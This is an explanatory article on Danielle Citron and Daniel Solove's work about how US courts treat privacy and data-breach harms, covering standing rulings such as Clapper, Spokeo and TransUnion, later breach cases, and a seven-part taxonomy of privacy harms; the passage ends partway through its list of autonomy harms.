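# Danielle Keats Citron and Daniel Solove on the legal recognition of privacy and data-breach harms

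## Why do American courts dismiss privacy lawsuits for lack of harm?

In the United States, a person whose data a company has leaked, misused or recorded wrongly can often show that the company was at fault and still lose in court. In privacy cases, judges frequently find that the person suffered no cognizable harm, meaning harm that the law accepts as a ground for a claim or remedy.

Danielle Keats Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, and Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, have written two articles about this problem. In *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), they argued that courts could assess the increased risk of identity theft after a data breach, and people's anxiety about it, with tools that other areas of law already use. In *Privacy Harms* (2022), they classified the harms caused by privacy violations of every kind and examined when courts should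 require proof of harm at all.

By the time of the first article, people had filed hundreds of data-breach lawsuits over two decades. Most of these cases included evidence that the defendant had been careless with the data. Yet courts decided most of them on whether the plaintiff had been harmed, and hardly considered whether the defendant was at fault.

### Two demands for harm

A plaintiff in federal court has to show harm twice, first to establish standing, the constitutional requirement of a sufficient personal stake in the case. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court derives the standing rules from those two words. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) breaks standing into three parts: the plaintiff must have an injury, the defendant must be its likely cause, and a court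 must be able to remedy it. Privacy cases mostly fail on the injury requirement. The plaintiff must have an "injury in fact", one that is concrete, affects the plaintiff in particular, and has already happened or is imminent. A federal court cannot hear a claim without such an injury, however badly the defendant behaved, and Congress cannot waive the requirement.

The second demand comes from the claim itself, because most claims in contract and in tort (the law of civil wrongs) require the plaintiff to prove harm. Courts have been reluctant to treat a website's privacy policy as a contract, and they usually expect a plaintiff who sues for breach of contract over a broken privacy promise to show an economic loss. In *Rudgayzer v. Yahoo!* the court held that the mere disclosure of personal information, with no showing of actual harm, could not support the claim. The main exception is the privacy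 torts, four civil wrongs that include intrusion and the publication of private facts, for which courts accept emotional distress alone as harm.

Legislators have tried to spare plaintiffs this second requirement. Several privacy statutes contain a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over violations without waiting for a government agency. Some also provide statutory damages, sums set by the statute that a court should award without proof of the amount lost. Judges have sometimes required proof of harm anyway. The Privacy Act of 1974, which covers personal records held by federal agencies, sets a minimum payment, but in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) the Supreme Court limited it to people who could first prove some "actual damages". In *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012), the Court held that emotional distress alone did not count as actual damages under the Act.

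Article III does not bind state courts, and most of them have no equivalent rule, so a plaintiff who lacks standing in federal court may still be able to sue in state court. But she will usually have to prove harm there too, because it is an element of most claims. She also cannot always keep her case in state court. Many privacy suits are class actions, single lawsuits on behalf of many people with similar claims. Under the federal Class Action Fairness Act, a defendant can move a class action worth more than $5 million from state to federal court if at least one class member and one defendant are citizens of different states.

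The two requirements are separate in principle, but Solove and Citron observed in *Risk and Anxiety* that judges think about harm in nearly the same way at both stages, so what the Supreme Court says about standing influences the rest of the law. Three of its rulings account for most of that influence.

### *Clapper*: how likely must a future harm be?

The earliest of these cases concerned government surveillance, not companies or their customers. In 2008 Congress widened the government's power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. On the day the law was passed, a group of lawyers and of human rights, labor and media organizations sued to have it declared unconstitutional and to stop the surveillance. Their work involved confidential conversations with people overseas whom the government was likely to be watching, so they expected their own side to be intercepted too. They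 said they had given up certain phone calls and emails and had taken on costs, such as travel to meet people in person.

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), ruled against them by five votes to four. A threatened injury, Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority, must be "certainly impending". The court of appeals had asked only for an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception, and he rejected that standard as too loose. He then went through everything that would have to happen before the plaintiffs came to harm:

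- The government would have to target the plaintiffs' particular contacts.
- It would have to use this law and not one of its other surveillance powers.
- The special court that reviews such surveillance would have to approve.
- The interception would have to succeed.
- The plaintiffs' own words would have to be in what the government collected.

Alito regarded this as a chain of speculation. The plaintiffs had no actual knowledge of whom the government was targeting. The money they had spent did not give them standing either, because people "cannot manufacture standing" by paying to protect themselves against a harm that is not certainly impending.

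In a footnote, however, the Court acknowledged that a "substantial risk" of harm is sometimes enough. It did not explain how large a risk is substantial, so lower courts had to decide that in data-breach cases. After a thief took backup tapes belonging to Science Applications International Corporation, the people whose data was on them argued that they were nearly ten times more likely than before to become victims of identity theft. The court hearing their case called the size of the increase irrelevant because it did not make identity theft certainly impending. The Seventh Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, took a different view in *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus Group*, a suit by customers of a hacked department store. The judges reasoned that hackers who steal shoppers' data presumably mean to use it sooner or later.

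It is not obvious that courts should have applied *Clapper* so strictly in these cases. Alito wrote in the opinion that the Court is "especially rigorous" about standing when a case would require it to decide whether another branch of government has acted unconstitutionally, and that it had often found no standing in intelligence matters. A shopper's lawsuit against a store involves neither intelligence matters nor the constitutionality of another branch's actions.

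### *Spokeo*: what makes a harm concrete?

After *Clapper*, which was mostly about the timing of harm, *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016) addressed what kind of harm gives a plaintiff standing and whether Congress can decide that by statute.

Spokeo ran a "people search engine", a website with profiles of private individuals, which employers used to look into prospective hires. Its profile of a man named Robins falsely described him as wealthy, married, a father and a professional. The errors were flattering, but Robins said they hurt his chances of finding work because employers would think him overqualified or unwilling to move his family. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a federal law governing the accuracy, use and disclosure of reports about consumers, including those used for credit and hiring. The trial court found no injury. The Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that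 Congress had given people a right to sue over violations and that this was enough to establish injury.

The Supreme Court disagreed with that last step. It held that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury even when a statute gives a right to sue, and that a "bare procedural violation" without real harm is not enough. The Court cited an incorrect zip code as an example of an error too trivial to matter. Intangible harms can still be concrete. To decide whether one is, judges should ask whether it has a "close relationship" to a harm that English or American courts have traditionally accepted as a basis for a lawsuit, and they should give weight to the judgment of Congress. Even a risk of real harm can sometimes be enough.

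The errors in Robins's profile were plainly more serious than a wrong zip code and less serious than a ruined career, but the justices did not decide whether they gave him standing. They sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which decided that he did have standing. The justices left open how to tell when a procedural violation is itself an injury, and the lower courts soon gave conflicting answers. Citron and Solove compare two FCRA cases from 2018. The Third Circuit allowed job applicants to sue an employer that had rejected them without first showing them their background checks, even though the checks were accurate. The Ninth Circuit held that an applicant could not sue a prospective employer that had not given him a copy of his credit report, because the employer would have rejected him anyway based on accurate information in the report.

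The Congressional Research Service describes another pair of rulings, about shops that printed too much of a customer's card number on a receipt. One court of appeals found that printing ten digits caused no concrete harm, while another found that printing sixteen did. These rulings can be reconciled more easily than the hiring cases, because sixteen digits is normally a whole card number.

### *TransUnion*: a false label in a file

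The third ruling also arose under the FCRA. TransUnion, a large credit-reporting agency, added an alert to some of its credit reports warning businesses that a customer might be on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Its software compared the customer's first and last names with the names on the list. It did not check birth dates or Social Security numbers, Courthouse News Service reported, so anyone who shared a name with a listed person could come up as a "potential match".

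Sergio Ramirez learned of his match in 2011, when he tried to buy a car on credit. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists* (2021) that a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, turned him down because his name was on a "terrorist list". The dealership asked his wife to buy the car instead. Ramirez then requested his file from TransUnion and received two mailings that he suspected were incomplete. He sued on behalf of all 8,185 people who had received such mailings, including himself.

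The class claimed that TransUnion had not followed reasonable procedures to keep its files accurate. It also claimed that the company's mailings did not disclose the whole file or explain consumers' rights in the way the FCRA requires. Those requirements are meant to let consumers find and correct errors before anyone else sees them, as the law firm Jones Day explained in *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021). A jury sided with the class on every claim. According to Solove and Citron's *Standing and Privacy Harms* (2021), it awarded each member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, or just over $60 million for the class. The Ninth Circuit cut the total to about $40 million but agreed that every member had standing.

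In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed, again by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, applied the test from *Spokeo* and chose as the traditional counterpart defamation, which means damaging someone's reputation with a false statement to others. He found that the 1,853 class members whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had suffered a harm close enough to defamation. The other 6,332 had not, because defamation requires that the statement reach someone else and the label had stayed in TransUnion's files. Kavanaugh compared their reports to an insulting letter that is never sent, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* (2021). Disclosures inside the company or to the plaintiffs themselves did not change the result.

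The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their reports at any time, and that this risk was itself a harm. Kavanaugh answered that a person exposed to a future harm may seek an injunction, a court order to prevent it, "so long as the risk of harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial" (quoted in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm No Standing*). But standing to seek an injunction does not necessarily bring standing to seek damages, and this class wanted only money. Damages compensate for past harm, and by the time of trial the risk to these people had not materialized. *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, notes that the Court again drew on defamation law, where publication is critical to damages.

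The plaintiffs in *Clapper* sought a declaration and an injunction, so its footnote about "substantial risk" concerned a suit to prevent future surveillance. Data-breach victims usually want compensation, and after *TransUnion* a substantial risk of identity theft is no longer enough on its own to give them standing to sue for it.

Only Ramirez had standing to sue over the mailings. SCOTUSblog reported that none of the others had shown that they even opened the envelopes. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had voted with the majority in *Clapper*, wrote the main dissent. He argued that people had historically been able to sue simply because their own legal rights were violated, and he noted in a footnote that state courts might still hear claims like these.

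The Court did not say how close a "close relationship" has to be, which matters for newer privacy laws because many of them create rights with no obvious counterpart in older case law. The Congressional Research Service advised Congress that a right to see the data a company holds about you resembles the FCRA right to request a complete credit file, and so might not support a federal lawsuit when a company ignores it.

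### "Visceral and vested"

Solove and Citron offered an explanation for this pattern in *Risk and Anxiety*, three years before *TransUnion*. They wrote that judges want harm to be "visceral", meaning easy to see and measure, and "vested", meaning that it has already materialized. They traced this preference to the nineteenth century, when tort claims required a physical injury or a loss of property. The theft of a Social Security number, unlike a broken leg, usually has neither quality, because the thief may keep the number for years before using it, and until then the victim's finances look unchanged.

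One federal judge dismissed a case because the plaintiffs' credit information and bank accounts looked the same after the breach as before. Other judges have treated the cost of credit monitoring as an attempt to manufacture an injury. Courts have been least receptive to claims of anxiety, and one held that anxiety based on risk alone could not create standing, even if the plaintiffs' fears were rational.

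Citron and Solove's claim that courts require harm to be "vested" has held up better than their claim that courts require it to be "visceral." The first describes *Clapper* well, and it describes the denial of standing to 6,332 class members in *TransUnion* even better. The second is a weaker account of the Supreme Court, which said in *Spokeo* that intangible harms can qualify and in *TransUnion* accepted reputational harm for 1,853 class members without requiring each to prove a lost loan or job. It fits the lower courts' data-breach decisions more closely, though even these were mixed by 2018. The Sixth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits had all found standing based on an increased risk of identity theft, but in those cases the plaintiffs could point to hackers with an evident criminal purpose or to someone who had already tried to misuse the data.

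## Can the risk of identity theft, and anxiety about it, count as injuries?

People whose data leaked in a breach usually claim three kinds of harm: a higher risk of identity theft, time or money spent guarding against it, and anxiety. Solove and Citron argued in *Risk and Anxiety* that courts were wrong to reject these claims.

### Why these claims failed

In most cases, the claims for distress and for the cost of precautions depended on the claim about the risk of identity theft. In *Reilly v. Ceridian Corp.* (2011), people sued a company after a hacker broke into its system. The Third Circuit held that their "conjectures" about identity theft had not "come true", and that whether they ever did would depend on the hacker's skill and intentions. Because the judges considered the risk speculative, they could dismiss the claim for money spent on precautions for the same reason. They rejected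 the distress claims with hardly any discussion.

Solove and Citron cite *Reilly* as an example of a court relying on *Clapper*, but *Reilly* came before the Supreme Court decided *Clapper* in 2013. Lower courts were therefore already reluctant to recognize these injuries before the ruling that they largely blame for that reluctance.

Statistics did not help plaintiffs either. In the case over the stolen SAIC backup tapes, the court called a nearly tenfold rise in risk irrelevant. The judge was partly right, because a multiple means little without a starting figure. Ten times a risk of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 100, while ten times 1 in 20 is 1 in 2. But that is a reason to ask for the starting figure rather than ignore the multiple.

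In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus Group*, the Seventh Circuit paid more attention to who had the data. Hackers had stolen it with malware, and fraudulent charges had already appeared on some customers' cards. The store had also told customers that they were at risk, which the judges treated almost as an admission. That inference is awkward because it gives companies a reason to play down breaches.

### What changes on the day of the breach

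A thief has to use a stolen card number quickly, before the bank cancels it, but can wait to use a Social Security number, which is hard to change. One court held it against the plaintiffs that a year had passed without fraud, although a careful thief would wait. Solove and Citron warned in *Risk and Anxiety* that if victims have to wait for the fraud, the legal deadline for suing may pass first. Even if victims can still sue, they may be unable to prove which breach the thief got the data from.

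When identity theft occurs, it costs most victims little but a few a great deal. In 2012, the median loss was $300, but the average cost of repairing the damage was $1,769.

None of this proves that the risk is itself a harm. Ryan Calo, another American law professor who writes about privacy, argued in 2011 that a risk of privacy harm is no more a harm "than a chance of a burn is a burn". He did accept that a breach victim's anxiety was a harm.

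Solove and Citron replied that breach victims, unlike someone cooking near a hot stove, already bear losses because of the risk. They buy monitoring and insurance and spend hours checking their accounts. Some may put off buying a house or looking for a new job because a thief could ruin their credit report during the process.

They also asked readers to imagine someone selling two identical safes on eBay. Somebody has improperly disclosed the combination of one, and the owner cannot reset it. Nobody has opened that safe, but it will sell for less. In the same way, a person is worse off once a thief has their Social Security number, even before the thief uses it.

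The safes example is a better answer to Calo than the list of expenses, because a court can always say that the victim chose to spend the money. But a safe has a market price, which lets the seller measure her loss from the leak, while people have no lawful market for their own Social Security numbers. Solove and Citron look to insurance for a measure instead, since people regularly pay to be rid of a risk.

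Citron and Solove also had to explain why their theory would not make every risk a harm. A reckless driver endangers everyone he passes, but no one expects him to compensate them all. They answer that the danger he poses to other drivers ends once he has gone by, while the danger from a stolen Social Security number has no clear end.

### Risks and fears that courts already pay for

The strongest precedent for compensating risk comes from medicine. In *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990), a physician's error damaged a woman's intestines and left her with an 8 to 16 percent chance of a bowel obstruction later in life. The Connecticut court held that she should receive compensation for that risk, "to the extent that the future harm is likely to occur". If an obstruction would cost her a hypothetical $50,000, she would receive $5,000 for a 10 percent chance of one. Courts have also allowed patients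 to sue when malpractice reduced their chance of recovery.

In its discussion of anxiety, *Risk and Anxiety* draws on cases about the fear of disease. In *Johnson v. West Virginia University Hospitals*, a police officer bitten by an AIDS patient was able to sue over his fear of contracting the disease. Most courts in such cases require proof that the plaintiff was actually exposed to HIV, but some do not.

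The privacy torts go further because they require no physical danger. The wrestler Hulk Hogan won $115 million in compensatory damages from the website Gawker after it posted a sex video of him. Plaintiffs don't have to be embarrassed, either. A patient can recover for breach of confidentiality if her doctor tells an outsider that she is in good health, because the doctor has betrayed her trust.

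Some of these precedents fit data breaches better than others. The woman in *Petriello* already had damaged intestines and the police officer had been bitten, so each court was adding to an existing physical injury. Breach victims often have nothing comparable. The privacy torts avoid this problem, but, as Solove and Citron acknowledge, they are not negligence claims, and a hacked company has usually been careless rather than malicious. Breach of confidentiality is probably the closest match, at least where people gave the company their data on the understanding that it would stay private.

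### Putting a price on the risk

Solove and Citron then proposed a test for deciding when risk counts as harm, and how much harm it counts as. A court would first weigh the likelihood of the possible injury against its size, so that even a small chance of a very serious injury could qualify. It would also consider how sensitive the data is and who has been able to access it. Data that looks trivial can be dangerous when combined with other data. A mother's maiden name is hardly a secret, for example, but many websites accept it as proof of identity when someone has forgotten a password. Finally, the court would consider anything likely to reduce the loss, such as a card company's policy of refunding fraudulent charges.

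Finally, a court would ask what precautions a reasonable person would take and what they would cost. For example, if a reasonable person would buy two years of credit monitoring at $120 a year, the harm to each person is $240, whether that person spent $1,000 on protection or nothing.

This is how *Risk and Anxiety* deals with the worry in *Clapper* that plaintiffs will manufacture an injury by spending money. If the court ignores what they actually spent, they gain nothing by spending more. But the solution weakens the first reply to Calo. Someone who bought nothing and lost no time still receives $240, which makes sense only if the risk is itself the injury, so the theory depends on the example of the safes rather than on plaintiffs' actual expenses.

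Monitoring is also an imperfect measure, because it warns people about fraud only after it has reached their credit report and does not tell them if a thief has emptied their bank account. Where no effective precaution exists, Solove and Citron would have the court ask how much insurance against the risk would cost.

The test for anxiety is simpler. It is whether a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position would be anxious about whatever risk remains. One objection is that distress is easy to feign and hard to disprove. Solove and Citron reply that criminal courts regularly decide what was in a defendant's mind, and to a much higher standard of proof. Tal Zarsky reviewed the article favorably for Jotwell in 2019, but still thought that intangible harms were easier to fake and that a definition of them might be too open-ended. He also doubted that courts were a good place to improve data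 security, because litigation is expensive and judges usually lack the expertise.

A reasonableness test protects defendants against hypersensitive plaintiffs and some dishonest ones, but it gives judges no way to put a dollar amount on reasonable anxiety. For risk, they can use the price of monitoring.

The article applies the two tests to eight situations. Four of them show where the line falls:

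- **Hackers take many people's data and defraud some of them, but not the plaintiff.** This is harm, because the hackers have shown what they want the data for.
- **A thief steals a laptop.** If the data on it is encrypted and the thief does not have the key, that counts against finding harm. Without encryption the case could go either way, depending on whether the thief probably wanted the data or just the laptop.
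- **Someone throws paper records into a dumpster, and the owner later recovers them all.** This is not harm, even if they are medical records. It is so unlikely that a criminal found them, copied them and put them back that anxiety about it would be unreasonable.
- **A hospital employee looks through a celebrity's medical file.** There may be no risk of fraud here, but the distress is reasonable and counts as harm.

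So the proposal would not give every recipient of a breach notice a claim. But many cases would depend on facts about the thief that neither side knows. When hackers took the data, Solove and Citron would presume a criminal motive, as the Seventh Circuit did in *Remijas*.

### Breach rulings since *TransUnion*

In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court ruled out damages suits based on risk alone, but it took no position on whether emotional harm could give a plaintiff standing. Several appeals courts have since allowed breach victims to sue when they combine the risk with something that has already happened to them.

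The Third Circuit, which had decided *Reilly*, did so in *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022). A ransomware gang had posted a former employee's data on the dark web, an anonymous part of the internet where criminals trade stolen information. The court held that a person at substantial risk of identity theft can seek damages if knowing about the risk has already harmed them, for example by causing distress or leading them to pay for monitoring. Of the rulings since *TransUnion*, this is the closest to the 2018 article. The main difference is that the court considered what the plaintiff had actually felt or spent.

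In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), a case about stolen pharmacy records, the First Circuit found an injury to a patient whose data nobody had yet misused, relying on the risk of misuse together with the time she had lost in responding to it. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the Second Circuit treated the exposure of a former employee's Social Security number to hackers as an injury in its own right, and the cost of her precautions as another.

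The Fourth Circuit has been much less willing to count risk. Four people sued a car and home insurer after a breach that affected nearly three million people, alleging that hackers had used its online quoting tool to collect driver's license numbers. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025), Judge Richardson held that the two who had found their numbers on the dark web could seek damages, because the listing resembled the harm addressed by the tort of publicizing private facts. He held that the other two could not, even though hackers had their numbers as well and might post them at any moment, because he regarded that risk as the same speculation the Supreme Court had rejected in *TransUnion*.

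Richardson was bound by an earlier Fourth Circuit case, *Beck v. McDonald* (2017), which held that a 33 percent chance of identity theft was not a substantial risk. The woman in *Petriello* recovered damages for a risk of at most 16 percent. The probability determined how much she received, whereas in the Fourth Circuit it determines whether a breach victim can sue over the risk at all. Richardson said in a footnote that a lower probability might be enough if the injury were more drastic, which is close to Solove and Citron's sliding scale, but he did not decide the point.

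Richardson also held that neither lost time nor distress gives a plaintiff standing unless the harm she fears is imminent, because any plaintiff could claim them. The two losing plaintiffs would probably have succeeded under the article's test, since criminals had taken their data and had already posted other people's data from the same breach. Richardson acknowledged that the risk might have been enough in other circuits, but he thought those courts had not considered everything that must happen before a particular person suffers fraud. Someone has to obtain her license number, combine it with other information about her, and use it before the number changes.

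Even the part of *Holmes* that favored plaintiffs is disputed. Lawfare framed the question as whether a license number posted in "shady corners of the internet" is close enough to an affair reported on the front page of a newspaper. The Seventh Circuit had already decided in a nearly identical case that it was not, because a license number is neutral information rather than an embarrassing secret.

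In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge's dismissal and allowed plaintiffs to sue over disclosure alone, without having to allege fraud or financial loss. An employee of AmeriBen, a health plan administrator, had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet of members' names, claim numbers, treatment dates and bills to other members. More than 74,000 people were affected, according to Bloomberg Law's report on the dismissal, *IEC Group Defeats Consumer Class Action Over 2022 Data Breach* (2025). Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer (2026) explain in *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing* that the judges compared the email to a breach of confidence, and also to a breach of contract, because AmeriBen had allegedly promised to protect the data.

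Solove and Citron had used breach of confidentiality to show that distress alone can be an injury. The Ninth Circuit used it to find an injury in the disclosure itself, whether or not the plaintiffs were distressed. That reasoning helps people whose medical details have gone to the wrong address, but it does little for people whose data hackers have taken without disclosing it. In September 2025 the same court had ruled against the parents of schoolchildren after a breach that affected more than three million children. The data may have included grades and special-education details but no Social Security numbers, and nobody had yet released any of it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Illuminate Education Defeats Appeal Over Breach of Student Data* (2025). A test based on risk might well find the school case stronger than the medical one, since a hacker is more likely than a fellow plan member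 to commit fraud.

Some trial courts are still open to claims closer to the article's theory. In January 2026 a federal judge in Wisconsin let a man who said he had spent time checking for identity theft pursue claims for past harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *90 Degree Benefits Stuck With California Claim Over Data Breach* (2026).

Waiting for fraud to happen, instead of suing over the risk of it, does not necessarily make a case easier. In June 2026 the First Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over a 2019 ransomware attack on a hospital in Puerto Rico, in which hackers allegedly accessed the records of 522,493 patients. In or after September 2023, the plaintiff discovered that someone had opened a cellphone account in her name. Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) reports that the judges accepted this as an injury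 but found no plausible link to the hospital. She had not said when the account was opened or that she was careful with her information elsewhere, and she had not shown that the stolen records contained the information needed to open it.

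## What kinds of harm do privacy violations cause?

A data breach mostly leaves people with a risk of fraud and anxiety about it. Other privacy violations cause more varied harm, as when a company sells data it promised to keep private, texts people who never agreed to hear from it, or gives a stalker his victim's address. In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove sorted these harms into seven types and argued that courts should accept most of them as cognizable.

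Solove's earlier taxonomy of privacy, published in the 2000s, classifies problems rather than harms. Chapman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Legal Lens*, summarize it as 16 kinds of privacy problem in four groups: collecting information, processing it, spreading it, and intruding on people's lives. A problem in this sense is any undesirable state of affairs, whereas a harm leaves a person or society worse off than before, so a judge deciding whether a plaintiff is injured needs a list of harms. Several problems can cause the same harm. For example, secretly watching someone and publishing her medical history are separate entries in the taxonomy, but both can cause distress.

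| Type | Meaning | Example | How courts treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bodily injury or death | A stalker buys a woman's work address and kills her there | They accept the injury, but often not the risk of one |
| Economic | Lost money, or a loss in the value of something | An identity thief makes purchases in someone's name | They accept even tiny losses, but disagree about lost time |
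| Reputational | Damage to someone's standing in the community | A credit report wrongly shows a bankruptcy | They have long accepted it, but hesitate over errors that nobody else has seen |
| Psychological | Emotional distress (painful or unpleasant feelings) or disturbance (disrupted peace and quiet) | Humiliation over a leaked photo; unwanted texts | They accept distress in privacy-tort cases and often doubt it elsewhere; most accept disturbance from calls and texts |
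| Autonomy | Restricted, undermined or unduly influenced choices | A company breaks its own privacy policy | They are inconsistent, and often look for some further loss |
| Discrimination | Entrenched inequality and disadvantage for people in particular groups | An employer uses data from a period-tracking app to deny a promotion | Tort law has no concept for it; a few statutes do |
| Relationship | Lost confidentiality and damaged trust | A member of an online fertility group reveals what others confided | They protect mostly professional relationships, such as doctor and patient |

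### Who is responsible for physical harm?

When a privacy violation leads to someone's death, the harm is clear and the legal dispute is over who is responsible. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), Liam Youens paid Docusearch, a data broker, to find out where Amy Boyer worked. The company hired someone to call Boyer and trick her into revealing the address. Youens then went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a broker or private investigator must take reasonable care in disclosing someone's information to a client, because it is foreseeable that some clients are stalkers.

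Citron and Solove think websites that make stalking easier should have a duty similar to a landlord's. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that the owner of an apartment building had to protect tenants from assault after earlier attacks in its hallways. Courts have not imposed a similar duty on these websites, partly because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post.

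Judges are less receptive when nobody has been hurt yet. Doxing means publishing personal details so that others can find and harass someone. The details often look harmless in themselves, such as a home address that may already be in the phone book. In a rare exception, *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002), the Ninth Circuit sided with abortion doctors who feared for their safety after an activist group posted their information online. Other doctors the group had doxed had been murdered.

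### What is a name or a clean record worth?

In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), cardholders sued the company for profiling them by their spending habits and using the profiles for marketing. They claimed appropriation, the privacy tort that covers using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit. An Illinois appeals court found no harm, reasoning that American Express created the value of its lists by categorizing and combining the names, and that it had not deprived any cardholder of whatever value their own name had.

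This is hard to fault as a statement about money, since the cardholders had lost none. They objected to the company using their purchase records without their consent. That sounds more like an autonomy harm than an economic one, although Citron and Solove discuss the case under economic harm.

Economic cases become harder when the loss is only a risk. Federal law forbids shops to print more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt. Citron and Solove show that courts disagree about violations by contrasting a Ninth Circuit ruling that extra digits caused no harm with *Muransky v. Godiva Chocolatier* (2019), in which three Eleventh Circuit judges likened printing the extra digits to a breach of confidence. But the *Muransky* ruling was no longer good law when the article came out in 2022, because the full Eleventh Circuit had reached the opposite result in October 2020, by seven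 votes to three (LexBlog, *$6.3MM FACTA Class Settlement Flushed on Spokeo Standing Grounds*, 2020).

David Muransky spent $19.26 on chocolate, got a receipt showing ten of his card's sixteen digits, and filed a class action less than a week later, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Muransky v. Godiva Chocolatier, Inc* (2020). His complaint expressly asked for nothing for personal injury. The full court threw out a $6.3 million settlement, a third of which would have gone to the lawyers, as Privacy World's *Godiva Been Dying to Tell You the Good News* (2020) noted. It distinguished the case in which a receipt showed all sixteen digits and the card's expiration date, as Bilzin's *Godiva FACTA Case Alters 11th Circ. View On Standing* (2020) explained. So the appeals courts disagree less about receipts than the article suggests.

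Citron and Solove defend the receipt rule by arguing that it lets everyone throw receipts away without shredding them. That is a good reason for Congress to pass the rule, but it does not explain what a customer has lost if he still has the receipt in his wallet.

Their case is stronger for inaccurate records. In *Sarver v. Experian Information Solutions* (2004), a man's credit report wrongly showed a bankruptcy. The Seventh Circuit held that he had not established actual damages because he had not yet applied for credit. Citron and Solove ask whether he should have had to go through the "charade" of seeking a loan to be turned down. A sensible person would wait until the report was fixed.

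Citron and Solove argue that an error in a credit file does immediate harm by spoiling what they call "data hygiene". Suppose a guest empties your drawers onto the floor, shoves your books into a corner and tracks dirt through your house. The house is worth as much as before, but you can't enjoy it and you have to clean it up. A false credit entry is a similar mess, and often harder to remove, because companies may ignore a request to correct it unless they fear a lawsuit.

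The analogy works well for someone who knows about the error and is trying to fix it, but less well for someone who doesn't know about it, because a homeowner would almost certainly notice dirt on the floor. The harm to a person unaware of the error is mostly the risk that a lender or employer will see the file, and *TransUnion* held that such a risk does not by itself give standing to seek damages.

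### Texts, calls and drained batteries

Emotional distress is the more familiar of the two psychological harms. Courts have recognized it in privacy-tort cases for about a century. Contract law generally excludes it, following the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), but judges make exceptions for personal contracts, such as those for wedding dresses or cosmetic surgery. Citron and Solove think courts could at least consider a similar exception for privacy.

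Disturbance is a milder harm, and most cases about it arise under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law that restricts unsolicited marketing calls and messages. In *Salcedo v. Hanna* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit held that a single unwanted text was only a momentary annoyance and did not give the recipient standing. The Seventh Circuit disagreed in *Gadelhak v. AT&T Services* (2020), comparing the buzz of a text to the ringing of an unwanted call.

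This conflict has ended since the article appeared. In July 2023 the full Eleventh Circuit held in *Drazen v. Pinto* that *Salcedo* was wrong, as Inside Class Actions' *Eleventh Circuit Updates Its Article III Standing Analysis* (2023) explained. Seven other circuits had already taken that view, according to McGuireWoods' *En Banc 11th Circuit Joins Sister Circuits* (2023).

The court's reasoning could help other privacy plaintiffs. One text is not offensive enough to win a case for intrusion upon seclusion, the privacy tort that protects people's solitude. But Manatt's *Eleventh Circuit Reverses Position on Standing, Single Text Sufficient* quotes the judges as saying that the harm from a text is "similar in kind" to the harm from intrusion and merely "smaller in degree". A month later, in *Muccio v. Global Motivation, Inc* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit repeated that Congress may decide "what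 degree of harm is enough" if the harm is of a traditional kind. That requirement also helps to explain why the same court rejected the receipt case, since a receipt that only the customer has seen discloses nothing to anyone and doesn't disturb the customer as a text would.

Before judges accepted annoyance as a harm, plaintiffs had to show a more tangible one. In *In re iPhone Application Litigation* (2012), iPhone users complained that Apple had broken its privacy promises by making it easy for apps to take their data without consent. The court accepted that they had alleged a harm because the transfers used up battery power, storage and bandwidth. In *Mey v. Got Warranty* (2016), another court counted as harms the prepaid minutes used by unwanted calls and the cost of the electricity to recharge the phone afterward.

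Citron and Solove call this an odd sort of legal fiction. The iPhone users pleaded lost battery life, which wasn't their real complaint, because a judge who accepts only tangible losses will accept even a fraction of a cent. The result is arbitrary. A plaintiff with a trivial cost can sue, while someone with a much more serious grievance but no cost can't. It also distorts the rest of the case, because a court weighing the plaintiffs' interests against the company's will get the balance wrong if it thinks the plaintiffs' interest is battery life.

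The *Mey* court did not rely on the fiction alone, since it also mentioned the plaintiff's wasted time. After *Drazen*, nobody should need the fiction to sue over a text message. Plaintiffs could still need it in cases like the one against Apple, because an app that copies someone's contacts in the background does not disturb her.

### Six ways to undermine a choice

Autonomy is the broadest of the seven types and the one that courts find hardest. Citron and Solove divide it into six:

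- **Coercion** is pressure that takes away someone's freedom to choose, as when a clinic refuses to treat a patient unless she hands over data for marketing. Citron and Solove found few cases, but expect that courts would readily call this a harm.
- **Manipulation** is undue influence over a decision, and the person may not notice it. Few people have sued over it, and they would struggle to prove that it caused a particular purchase.
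- **Failure to inform** means withholding what people need to know to make a decision or use their rights. Courts disagree about it, most clearly in cases about job applicants' background checks.
- **Thwarted expectations** result when a company uses data in ways that defeat people's choices, for example by breaking a promise in its privacy policy.
- **Lack of control** is the inability to decide what happens to one's data or to prevent its misuse.
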